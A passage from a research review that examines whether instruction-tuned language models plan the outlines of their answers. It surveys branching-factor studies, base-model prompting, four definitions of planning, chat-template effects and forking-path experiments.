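For about a million equally likely texts of 20 tokens, this correctly gives B = 2. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the team drew 50 samples for each prompt. For all but the shortest samples, they used the average negative log-probability per token in place of the entropy. A theorem supports this substitution by showing that the two values converge as a text gets longer.

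For long texts, the branching factor estimate is essentially a model's perplexity on its own text after nucleus sampling has removed the tail of unlikely tokens. The low self-perplexity that Li and colleagues found and the low branching factor are therefore largely one finding rather than two independent pieces of evidence. The branching factor also shows how the number of choices changes over the course of a text.

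Base and tuned models differ most at the start of a text. Tuning lowers the branching factor by a factor of two to five over whole texts, but at the first positions it can fall from 12 to 1.2. In the Llama models, tuning mattered more than model size, generation or the amount of information in the prompt. These figures come from sampling both models at p = 0.9, so they lack the correction for diversity used in the blueprint diagrams.

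The branching factor also tends to fall as a text goes on, in both base and tuned models. In Yang and colleagues' controls, the decline appeared even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which leaves very little to plan. This weakens the interpretation they suggest at one point, that the model may have "a certain generation plan to follow".

In a further test, they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and tuned models. They conclude that a model generally becomes more certain as it conditions on more of its own text, and that tuning separately lowers the branching factor overall and steepens its early decline. Unexpected content can temporarily raise the branching factor. For example, when a model was partway through a task, a message that invalidated part of the plan in its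 prompt raised the branching factor more than a message that all was going well. The rise was smaller in the more heavily tuned models.

Samples can remain different from one another even as the branching factor falls. Yang and colleagues illustrate the limits of their measure with two-token texts. One imaginary model chooses between two tokens at each step. Another chooses among four tokens at the first step, and that choice determines the second token. Both models can write four equally likely texts and have a branching factor of 2. The second model's texts differ from the start, but each is completely predictable after its first token. The branching factor therefore can't rule out that each base-model sample settles early into its own outline.

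The team also tried to show that models commit to a path. They cut reasoning texts by a tuned 8B model at the 25th or the 200th token, had the same model write a new ending, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. This is odd, because if the settings are unchanged and the starting texts are a fair sample, a new ending from the same model is, on average, as likely to be right as the original. Some other difference between the two conditions must have caused the drop, and without knowing what it was, we can't take the drop as evidence of commitment.

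The training stage that narrows the model most varies even within one family. On a story-writing task, instruction tuning cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO cut it by 25.6% and instruction tuning by 14.9%. In models that other developers released at each stage, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it slightly further, to 2.17. Much of the narrowing thus appears before any preference training.

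### Prompting the base model more fairly

Li and colleagues don't describe a prompt specifying what kind of document the base model should write, so part of the contrast in their diagrams may come from using bare questions as prompts. Later and concurrent work suggests that a fairer prompt reduces the contrast but doesn't eliminate it.

Lin and colleagues measured how much of an assistant's answer a base model would already predict. They had Llama 2 Chat 7B answer 1,000 questions, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the Chat model's next token. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The models disagreed mostly near the beginning of the answer and on words of style or structure, such as "However" and "Here". They mostly agreed on the words that carried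 the content.

The base model might still have written different answers on its own. About 8 tokens in 100 were outside its top three, and at each of those it would probably have continued the text differently, but the test always returned it to the Chat model's text before the next prediction. The test therefore shows that a base model largely agrees with the Chat model when it is partway through a Chat answer, but not how often it would start such an answer and keep to it.

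Yang and colleagues tested a less intrusive form of help, in which the base model Llama 3 70B wrote the text and the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor of the base model's text dropped rapidly. The team sees this as support for the idea that tuning steers a model onto narrow paths it already has. Fortier and colleagues observed that base-model metaphors converged after the words "Sure! Happy to help", which also supports this idea.

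The procedure itself may have caused part of the drop, though, because the tuned model took over at the steps where the base model was least certain. A single word can also decide what an answer is about, so the nudges may have affected content as well as style.

Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants with a fixed prompt, a method they call URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives three example questions with carefully written answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. When GPT-4 rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, the prompt raised Llama 2 70B's score from 3.70 to 4.72, above the 4.50 of Llama 2 Chat 70B. However, they always took the most likely token, so their results don't show how much the answers vary.

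Lake and colleagues filled that gap for the 7B models. They sampled five answers to each question and scored the similarity of each pair as the number of distinct word stems found in both answers, divided by the number found in at least one. One set of questions covered controversial topics, and the other consisted of open-ended requests, such as for advice.

| Model and prompt | Similarity, controversial questions | Average length | Similarity, open-ended questions | Average length |
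|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, headings only | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

URIAL closed about a third of the gap between the base model and the Chat model on controversial questions, and more than half on open-ended ones. Even the prompt in the first row contained the headings "Query" and "Answer", and a bare question might have produced a larger initial gap.

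The least similar pair of base-model answers to a controversial question had an average similarity of 0.02 with the headings and 0.16 with URIAL. This suggests that much of the gain came from getting rid of samples that had almost nothing in common. The longer answers may also explain some of the gain, but length can't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote much shorter answers to the controversial questions than the Llama model with URIAL did, yet its answers were almost twice as similar to each other.

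The fixed examples also make the test somewhat generous to the base model. Lin and colleagues wrote them in a common format, with a friendly opening, a list of points where suitable and a closing summary. A base model can copy this format, which probably explains some of the added similarity and makes the remaining gap more notable.

The gap barely narrowed when Lake and colleagues replaced the written examples with Llama 2 Chat's answers. On controversial questions, similarity among the base model's answers rose only to 0.25. Adding a summary of the Chat model's answer to the same question raised it to 0.26, still well below the Chat model's 0.36. Mistral 7B came closer to its tuned version. Its answers scored 0.17 with headings, 0.24 with URIAL and 0.31 with the summaries, compared with 0.35 for Mistral Instruct.

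Lake and colleagues are more optimistic about what base models can do. For each question, they compared five base-model answers with a given Chat answer and picked the most similar. With the summaries in the prompt, this best match scored 0.33 on open-ended questions, almost the same as the 0.34 between two Chat answers. A base model can therefore write an answer much like the Chat model's. But the best of five answers does not show that it would do so nearly every time, as a shared outline would require. The study also used small models and a narrow sampling setting, and its comparison of word stems does not measure the order of an answer's points.

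A story's opening words can establish the type of document without making the base model imitate an assistant. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories that began "Once upon a time", which the base models received as the start of the text to continue. Another language model labelled each story's main character's name, location, genre and five other features. The labels varied much more for the base models under every prompting method the study tried. Since all the stories had the same opening, uncertainty about the type of document can't explain much of this difference.

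In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7B OLMo 3 models on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt under the same settings. Diversity, measured as the average distance in meaning between outputs (0 means no difference), fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think version, which reasons before it answers, and 0.11 in the Instruct version. The true difference may be larger, because the developers recommend a higher temperature, and so more random sampling, for the base model than the study used.

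For story prompts, a score based on the number of unique n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low n-gram score may be partly due to loops, which narrow sampling encourages. Still, the tuned model seems to have told similar stories in quite varied words, so anchor spans would probably miss much of the similarity.

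Reinforcement learning alone did not have this effect. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with it directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO, and these kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Most were trained on specific kinds of task, such as mathematics or programming, so the result may not hold for rewards based on human preferences. On story prompts, these models also won only about half of their comparisons with the base model, which suggests the training barely changed their storytelling.

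The same study offers a way to check the effect of the prompt without changing it. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only the correct outputs. In one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss of diversity remained, and the rest came from the removal of wrong outputs. A program that passes the tests answers the question, so samples in which the base model wrote some other kind of document can't explain the 38%. On instructions with checkable constraints, 83.4% of the loss remained, but the programming result is more reliable because a text can meet the constraints without being a good answer.

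## What would count as planning a text

A hundred similar answers could come from a writer with a plan or from one with strong habits. To tell which, we need a definition of planning, and Li and colleagues never quite give one.

Four later papers define planning more exactly, but they disagree on whether holding information about later text is enough or whether that information must also affect what the model writes.

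### Four definitions

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) give the most permissive definition in *Parascopes*. A model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph or a whole outline, if content at that scale can be decoded from its hidden states before the model writes it. This definition leaves open how the model works and whether it plans in any human sense. They acknowledge that a powerful decoder might use correlations to infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that a failure to decode anything doesn't prove there was no plan.

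Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. They base their definition on causes instead. A model engages in "latent planning" if it has an internal representation of a particular token or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that token or concept at a later position, beyond the very next token.
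- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses the token or concept, which means words that prepare for it.

For example, a model might continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". If this is planning, a representation of "accountant" must cause both the noun and the "an" before it, since "a" would not fit. The words before "fox" in "a small, curious fox" would suit many animals, so they are not evidence that the model planned "fox".

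Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a test procedure. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many components called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. Suppose a model is about to write token n and will later write token m. A latent at an earlier position counts as planning for token m if it has both of these properties:

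- Future-token encoding: when the researchers pass the latent's direction through the model's output layer, token m is among the K highest-scoring tokens.
- Precursor influence: when they subtract a multiple of that direction from the hidden state and let the model write on, token n changes, at least one token between n and m changes, and token m disappears.

A latent that encodes a later token but affects the output only at the step just before that token counts as improvisation. A latent that encodes no later token is "neither", although it may still have an important function, such as keeping the output grammatical. The last class, "can't say", covers cases where the prompt already contains token m, the latent points equally to another later token, or the altered model writes nonsense.

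Precursor influence only requires the text in between to change. It doesn't require the original text to have led up to token m, which makes the test easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's. But it is also stricter in one way. Read literally, it can't count "an accountant" as planning, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" that could change.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward and backward planning a little differently. In forward planning, a model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of later "goal" tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only the definition of successful planning includes cause and effect, since it requires that the representations help to cause the goal tokens and that the tokens in between make the goal tokens more likely. By the paper's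 definition, then, a model could plan forward even if the representations had no effect. Below, "forward planning" has Hanna and Ameisen's stronger, causal sense.

### Six hard cases

All four definitions concern what happens inside a model, so applying them to a behaviour requires assuming a mechanism. The table applies them to six cases, each with an assumed mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen discuss the constant text, the counting and the capital of Texas. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions. The column for Maar and colleagues uses their definition of successful planning.

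| Case and assumed mechanism | Pochinkov and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints the same text, looking up each word by its position | Planning | Not planning | Improvisation | Not planning |
| Counts 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two each time | Planning | Not planning | Improvisation or can't say | Unclear |
| Recites a memorised speech, each phrase prompting the next | Planning | Not planning | Improvisation | Unclear |
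| Writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", with Austin represented at "Texas" | Planning | Forward planning only | Improvisation | Forward planning only |
| Follows a house template, with later sections represented from the start | Planning | Planning, if earlier text prepares for them | Planning if earlier text depends on them; can't say if the prompt lists them | Planning, if earlier text makes them likelier |
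| Commits to its points only after the first sentence | Planning from then on | Planning from then on, if later text prepares for them | The same | The same |

The constant text is Hanna and Ameisen's main example of why decoding isn't enough to show planning, since a probe could predict every word of it. Pochinkov and colleagues' formal definition partly answers this because it requires a decoder to do better than chance, and someone could predict a constant text just as well without looking at the hidden states. Whether this case counts as planning therefore depends on the baseline the decoder is compared with.

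Causal influence isn't enough by itself to count as planning. Suppose the model keeps a counter for its position in the text. Disturbing the counter would change the next word and everything after it, but the counter isn't a plan because it represents a position rather than any later word.

When a model counts by twos, its hidden state at "4" contains information about the coming "10". Someone who hadn't seen the sequence wouldn't have that information, but anyone who had read "0, 2, 4" could also predict the 10. A fair baseline for decoding is therefore a good prediction from the visible text. This matters for outlines because a reader can often guess the later sections of an answer from the question.

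Under Maar and colleagues' definition, whether counting by twos is planning depends on what "encode" means. The representation of 4 causes 6 and 8, and these make 10 more likely. If the representation of 4 also encodes properties of 10, such as being even, then counting is successful planning, which seems too generous. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would probably put a latent for small even numbers in the "can't say" class, because it would point to several later tokens at once.

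Reciting the memorised speech resembles counting if each phrase simply prompts the next. But a model could instead hold a single representation of "the Gettysburg Address" for as long as it recites. Removing that representation would change the next word, the words after it, and the ending. If the representation also pointed to a distinctive later word, such as "perish", it would pass Nainani and colleagues' test. It might also meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since it causes both the ending and the words that prepare for it.

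That would be an odd result, because the reciter never chose an earlier line for the sake of a later one. We could tell the two cases apart by changing only the ending. If we replace the last point in a model's plan, the text before that point should adapt, whereas a reciter's earlier lines should stay the same. Recitation is the case closest to the anchor spans.

Recitation can also produce false positives in a useful test of backward planning by Maar and colleagues. A model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The researchers then remove the first line and the last word of the second, and have the model fill in the missing word. If it often picks a word with the planned rhyme without seeing the first line, the rest of the second line must lead towards that rhyme. A memorised line would pass easily, whether or not the model had planned it. Maar and colleagues also run the test on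 lines written after they changed the model's intended rhyme, which provides a safeguard.

In the sentence about Texas, removing a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. Hanna and Ameisen would count that as forward planning, but they doubt that it is backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would classify the case as improvisation, although the model had chosen the city before writing its name. They have no separate category for content that a model chooses early but does not prepare for.

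Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in general as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, but neither their two conditions nor the other definitions require reasoning. A model that has learned a template, such as putting applications before ethics in every answer about technology, could therefore be planning, as long as it represents the ethics section early and that representation affects the text. If the model only has a habit of following benefits with risks, it is improvising, even though the finished answers could be identical.

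The definitions allow a plan to form after the first word. A model might choose its first sentence almost at random and then settle on an outline for the rest of the answer. A probe would then find no outline at the end of the prompt but might find all of it one sentence later. Base models could work this way and form a different outline in each sample.

### From a word to an outline

Most of these definitions were built around a single word, and they are hard to extend to a long text when the prompt already contains the outline. Li and colleagues' question about CRISPR-Cas9, for example, asks for an explanation of the process and then a discussion of "potential applications and ethical implications". Under Nainani and colleagues' rule, the words "applications" and "ethical" would count as "can't say", because a model that wrote about them might only be drawing on the question. Li and colleagues'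 questions about stress and productivity don't have this problem. A fairer CRISPR prompt would ask only how the technology works. If a model still moved on to applications and then ethics, that outline would have come from the model.

Suppose a model represents "applications, then ethics" when it starts to write. This counts as forward planning only if the representation controls which sections appear and in what order. Replacing ethics with costs in the representation should produce a section on costs, and reversing the order should put the ethics section first. Testing the order matters because a model could represent the two topics as an unordered set and put applications first by default, in which case it would have planned the content but not the outline.

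Backward planning would have to be visible before the ethics section begins. There are several sentences in which we could look for it:

- The opening might promise both uses and difficult questions.
- The explanation of the process might distinguish edits to body cells from edits to embryos, because later generations inherit only the latter and the ethical discussion will need the distinction.
- The applications section might mention embryo editing briefly and leave the controversy for later.
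- The last sentence on applications might remark that some of these uses are less welcome than others.

If costs replace ethics, these sentences should change. The explanation might include more detail on how hard it is to deliver the editing machinery into cells, and the applications section might cover what a treatment involves.

We could adapt the couplet test to check this. The model would write one set of answers normally and another with its representation altered to "applications, then costs". We would cut each answer off just before the last section, remove the original question, and have the unaltered model continue. If the earlier text had prepared for the planned section, the model should continue with costs more often after the altered answers than after the normal ones. Counting how often ethics follows applications would not be enough, since that order may be common in any writing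 about technology.

An opening sentence that announces the sections may come from a plan, but once written, it can guide the rest of the answer by itself. Running the test with and without that sentence would show whether the remaining text also set up what followed.

This is still an imprecise test. Hanna and Ameisen note that it is hard to measure whether a context licenses one specific word or many. This is even harder for whole sections, since almost any account of gene editing, for example, could lead into a section on ethics.

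Lists are a bigger problem for definitions that require backward planning. An answer about stress might recommend exercise, then sleep, then talking to a friend. The advice on exercise doesn't need to change because sleep comes next. A model could hold a complete list from the start that determines every point, yet the earlier text might show no sign of it beyond an opening such as "Here are three ways to manage stress".

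Hanna and Ameisen's definition would count most of this as forward planning only. Nainani and colleagues would probably miss it, because they assume that a plan for a later token always affects the tokens in between. They present this as a working assumption and don't claim their definitions are complete. But a person who wrote the same answer from a list of notes would be planning in any ordinary sense. So for outlines, evidence of forward planning would be an important result even without backward planning.

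A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the outline might be spread over many token positions, as Pochinkov and colleagues point out, or the model might work out the next section afresh at each paragraph break. Altering one hidden state could then leave other copies of the plan intact. Of the four, only Pochinkov and colleagues apply their definition directly to an outline. They tried to decode a short list of main points from the hidden state just after the prompt, scored its coverage and order separately, and recovered little beyond the general subject.

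### Outlines that a model writes down

The outline discussed so far is internal to the model. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan is represented in the model's hidden states and explicit when it is represented in the model's output. By this definition, an opening sentence that lists the coming sections is explicit planning. So is an outline in a reasoning trace, the reasoning that many newer models write before their answer.

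An explicit outline is easier to study than an implicit one because researchers can read it without a probe and alter it by editing text. But they still have to show that it affects the answer. The same habit could produce both the outline and the answer, so they could match even if the outline had no effect.

A model may also decide things in a different order from the one in which it writes them. Maar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models biased towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that rationalises it, which suggests that they settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. An outline in a trace could similarly be a written copy of an implicit plan, so explicit and implicit planning can occur in the same answer.

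Reasoning traces were developed mainly for tasks such as mathematics and programming. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) treats it as an open question whether thinking before answering also helps with long-form writing, where structure and tone matter as well as correctness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, compared models with and without such reasoning on two writing benchmarks and found very small gains. The cleanest comparison is for Qwen3-8B, because both conditions used the same model with different instructions:

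| Benchmark for Qwen3-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (writing) | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (writing) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| AIME 25 (mathematics) | 20.9 | 67.3 |

The team then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet sort the reasoning steps of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models into five types. On writing tasks, most steps set subgoals, and the models rarely checked their work or backtracked. In mathematics, they often did both, which helped them reach correct answers.

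This is reasonable evidence that reasoning models make some kind of plan before they write. It's weaker evidence that they write outlines, because a subgoal could be "keep the tone friendly" as easily as "discuss ethics after applications". The small gains also have several possible explanations. The model might already organise its answers well without a written plan, through an implicit plan or habit. It might write a good outline but not follow it closely. The benchmark scores might also be insensitive to structure.

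Liu and colleagues built one check of whether a model acts on its trace, but it covers revisions, not outlines. When the model criticises its draft, their training method gives that passage a reward of +1 if the problem is real, the proposed revision fits the grading criteria, and the final answer carries it out, and −1 otherwise. Adding this reward raised the 8B model's WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8. Because the reward combines three judgements, we can't tell how much of the gain came from carrying out the revisions. The score also doesn't measure how often the models follow an outline.

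Some outlines appear in traces because a developer asked for them. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) includes a prompt with instructions to consider the reader, plan and, except for very easy requests, write a short draft before the final text. The prompt also requires the reasoning to match the finished writing. A match therefore shows that the model can follow these instructions, but not that it outlines spontaneously. *From Thinking to Output* (2025) contains criteria for a related but separate question, whether a model's reasoning covers the points of an outline that the user supplied.

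A direct test would start with outlines that the model wrote in its reasoning trace without being told to. Researchers could swap two sections of the outline, or replace one with a new topic, and then have the model write the answer. If the answer followed the edited outline, the written plan would be at least partly determining its structure. If the answer returned to the original order, that order probably came from the prompt, a pattern learned in training or an implicit plan.

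For the same reason, studies of implicit planning need to rule out written plans. Hanna and Ameisen did this for some tasks by instructing their Qwen3 models not to reason before answering. Llama 2 Chat had no separate reasoning stage, so any outline it wrote for the 2024 answers would have to be in the answers themselves. With a newer model, a hundred answers might be similar because the model wrote similar outlines in its reasoning traces. Comparing only the answers, as Li and colleagues did, would not reveal those outlines.

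## Explanations of the shared outline that need no plan

A shared outline is strong evidence of a plan only if it would be unlikely without one, and at least four other things could produce it. The question may already contain the points, the model may repeat stock phrases from its training, or the chat format may narrow what the model writes. The answers may also begin alike, with each later part following from the text before it. Several of these explanations can be true at once. None of them rules out planning, but the similarities they explain are not evidence of a plan.

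### Points that come from the question

Li and colleagues' CRISPR prompt lists the answer's sections in order, so a model that covers them may just be following instructions. The prompts about stress, productivity and quantum computing give only a subject, and the one about Python and JavaScript asks for differences without listing any.

A question can suggest points without listing them. Most people asked how to deal with stress would probably think of exercise and sleep. If this explains the shared outline, agreement should vary between questions, and human answers to the same question should also share an outline.

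Agreement varies by question. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, each model's answers varied least, on average, when the topic was time. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. However, most of the answers about time mentioned a river even though the prompt didn't, so a question can leave the content open and still get much the same answer most of the time.

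Essays written by people fit this explanation less well. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same public debates. The models were more likely to open with a thesis, support it and end with a proposal. In a set of debates from the New York Times, 29.4% of the models' transitions from a supporting passage were to a proposal, compared with 12.3% of the human writers'. In a second set, the figures were 17.7% and 7.2%. The questions alone therefore don't determine this structure.

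Such comparisons are a little unfair, though, because the human essays have many authors, while a hundred samples from one model are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. That person's answers might share an outline too. Comparing models from different developers is fairer, and Namuduri and colleagues found that these models' texts were closer in structure to each other than to human texts. But the models may have learned from much of the same data, which would make them less independent than separate human authors.

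A defender of planning can also accept that the points come from the question. A student given a three-part exam question may still plan the answer, and the plan will contain those three parts. A question also doesn't usually supply the exact wording of an answer, yet on average a quarter of the RLHF answers shared a run of 25 tokens. Answers that begin by repeating a long question could share such a run, but the shorter questions are too short for that.

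### Stock phrasing

Chatbots often begin by restating the question and end with a stock summary or offer of further help. These habits would raise the overlap at the beginning and end of answers, where Li and colleagues found the most. If stock phrasing explains the anchor spans, they should consist mostly of generic wording, and many should also appear in answers to unrelated questions. One could check this by removing every span that recurs across prompts, but the published counts come only from comparing answers to the same prompt.

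Shaib, Elazar and colleagues studied sentence patterns instead of exact phrases (*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, 2024). Their method labels each word with its part of speech and looks for recurring sequences of labels across a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

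When models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their texts contained at least one common six-word pattern, compared with 38% of human texts. Length accounts for some of this difference, because a longer text has more chances to contain a pattern. Per word, the tuned version of OLMo 7B used such patterns at almost the same rate as the human summaries (0.041 compared with 0.040). Llama 2 Chat 70B, probably the model in the blueprint diagrams, had a rate of 0.123, about three times the human rate. In summaries of medical evidence, a formulaic genre, the human rate was higher than that of either model.

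OLMo's developers released its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the patterns there. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The list contained 75% of the patterns that OLMo tended to repeat, but only 34% of other sequences. A pattern that is common in one set of English texts will usually be common in another, so this result is less striking than it looks.

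At OLMo's first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training, perplexity had already fallen to about 200 on text that matched the patterns and about 500 on other text. The model had therefore learned most of the patterns long before any preference training, although later training could have made it use them more often.

A six-word pattern is much shorter than an outline, but there is also evidence of larger templates. Namuduri and colleagues found that models kept the same structure in the stories about a leader being told a secret when the prompt changed the secret. *Argument Collapse* reports something similar for essays. Even with prompts meant to produce more variety, 89.7% of the models' paragraphs in the New York Times set consisted of argument, compared with 71.5% of the human ones.

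Jiang and colleagues left the question of why answers from different models sometimes match word for word to future research. The models could have been trained on the same text or on each other's outputs. Either would fit the stock-phrasing explanation, since two separate models can't be following one stored plan, although they could have learned to make similar plans.

A model that follows a template may represent its later parts from the start, so stock phrasing is compatible with planning. Stock phrasing would also be a poor explanation for anchor spans that make specific points about the subject, so spans specific to one question would support planning better than stock phrases do.

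### The chat format

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template itself might narrow the range of answers. If so, removing it should make the same model's answers to the same instruction more varied.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on five tuned models and nine tasks. Answers varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The table gives the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, where 0 means no difference. The explanatory questions, such as how muscles grow, resemble those in the blueprint study. In the story task, the model continues a short opening.

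| Model | Questions, full template | Questions, no template | Stories, full template | Stories, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini Instruct | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The effect is consistent, but the template doesn't explain all the similarity. Without it, Llama 3's answers to the questions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. On those questions, Tülu 3's answers were more varied with the template than any other model's were without it, so the choice of model mattered more than the template.

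The exact markers made little difference. When the team replaced them with meaningless ones, or kept only plain labels for the user and the assistant, diversity recovered only partly. The dialogue layout alone was enough to reduce it. Removing the template also made the model less certain about its next token, especially near the start of an answer.

Some of the added variety in this comparison may come from worse answers, because a tuned model's later training rarely includes instructions without the chat template. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the template and found that dropping it at test time cut accuracy on a set of math problems from 39% to 24%.

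They also trained a copy of that model on the same kind of instructions without a chat format. This copy got 44% of the mathematics problems right, so it had learned to answer. On the explanatory questions, its answers had an average distance of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for the copy that used the template. This is the best evidence that the format itself narrows answers, because neither copy was tested in an unfamiliar format.

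The result for stories was weaker. The copy trained without any chat format scored 0.40 and the one trained with the template scored 0.36, but prompting the second copy without the template raised its score to 0.47. Most of the gain from a bare prompt on this task therefore seems to come from prompting the model in a different format from the one used in training.

The format can also affect comparisons between base and tuned models. Yang and colleagues put the tuned models' prompts in the official chat template. The gap in branching factor was largest, at about ten to one, when the prompt was a string of random characters, with no question to supply any points. A tuned model probably has only a few standard replies to gibberish, while a base model can continue it in almost any way.

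The template could also work by prompting the model to plan. If the model had just settled on an outline, we would expect greater certainty at the start of its answer. The experiments by Yun and colleagues don't distinguish between these interpretations. They compared whole answers and left variation in the structure of longer texts to future work, so it isn't clear whether the template even affects the order of points.

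### Early commitment

RLHF models give only a few openings much probability, so their samples tend to begin alike. Each later sentence might then follow from the text already written, without the model representing anything further ahead. If so, a later point becomes likely only once the text has led up to it, and a different early word can change the rest of the answer.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model wrote a story in which a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota crashed into a lamp post. New continuations from the opening alone often had the investigator find a driver in the car. A visit to a scientist's laboratory recurred only when the continuations started much later, after the story had identified the driver as a missing physicist. The visit follows from the text before it. The driver is harder to interpret, because the model could have planned him from the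 beginning or could simply be adding what people expect to find in a crashed car.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for single tokens that change a text's outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they replaced that token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten alternatives, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. A second model recorded the outcome, such as the final answer to a question.

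In one case, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model named Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning, after which the outcomes converged on Mia Sara. Some forks were much less obvious. In a mathematics problem, the answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

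The team tested 30 texts per task for abrupt changes in the mix of outcomes. They found at least one change in 63% of texts for a letter puzzle and in 27% to 43% for mathematics and knowledge questions, but in only 7% of stories, or about two. The story task is also a weak test of outlines because the prompt supplied two possible endings and the outcome was only which one the model used, so stories with completely different middles could count as the same outcome.

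A second measure suggests that stories are less settled than this. Let h be the probability, at a given step, of sampling a token that would greatly change the mix of outcomes. The chance of getting through a text of T tokens without sampling one is

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

If h were 1% at every step, S would be 27% after 130 tokens. The average was also 27% for the stories, and between 13% and 33% for the other tasks. (The formula in the paper is one minus the product of the h values, which would rise towards 1 as a text gets longer. This must be a slip, since the published curves fall.) The two measures can disagree because an unlikely token hardly affects the average mix of outcomes at its own position, while the survival measure adds up many small risks.

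Some of these shifts may be noise. The calculation, as printed, weights each continuation by its probability, although sampling already makes likely continuations more common, so one or two of the 30 continuations could dominate the result.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that people usually have some intention before they speak, while language models may decide what to say as they go. They make an exception for models with hidden reasoning. Someone who says "hole" when they meant "hotel" will correct the word, but a model may continue with a story about a hole. Holtzman, one of the colleagues, also co-wrote the blueprint paper, which interprets a different pattern as evidence of thinking ahead.

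A fork doesn't show that there was no plan before it. A model that has planned a story about a hotel can't delete the word "hole" once it has sampled it, so its best option may be to make a new plan around that word. A lack of forks isn't evidence of planning either, because the question may allow only one sensible outcome. Someone who thinks models plan could also accept that the model commits early, and say that it forms its plan in the first sentence. The disagreement would then be about whether, after that sentence, the model already represents the later points or reaches them one at a time.

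### Why answers come back together

The simplest form of early commitment can't explain the diagrams of anchor spans. If every passage depended only on the one just before it, nothing would bring two answers back to the same wording after they diverged. If 10% of the answers still following the common text diverged permanently at each paragraph, only 53% would still follow it after six paragraphs, and the others would share little with them. But in the RLHF diagrams, most answers reach the same spans after stretches of differing text.

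The model can work out the next point at the paragraph break, so it doesn't need to have stored the later span while writing the differing text. The question and every point already made are still in its context. After any of three different paragraphs about exercise, the most likely next paragraph in an answer about stress might be one about sleep, with the same opening phrase. If that phrase has an 80% probability in each case, about 80 of 100 answers will contain it, regardless of how they described exercise.

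This explanation combines the others. The question limits which points the response can cover, the conversation format determines the kind of document, stock phrasing makes certain words likely, and the text already written shows which points remain. Li and colleagues describe RLHF models as converging on spans "from which they can reliably predict their own future". That description would apply equally to a model that keeps returning to likely text.

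The random-prefix experiment by Yang and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. The branching factor fell again soon after they inserted random tokens, so a text can become predictable again after a disruption. But the experiment supports only part of the explanation, because the branching factor doesn't measure whether the text also returned to the content it would otherwise have covered.

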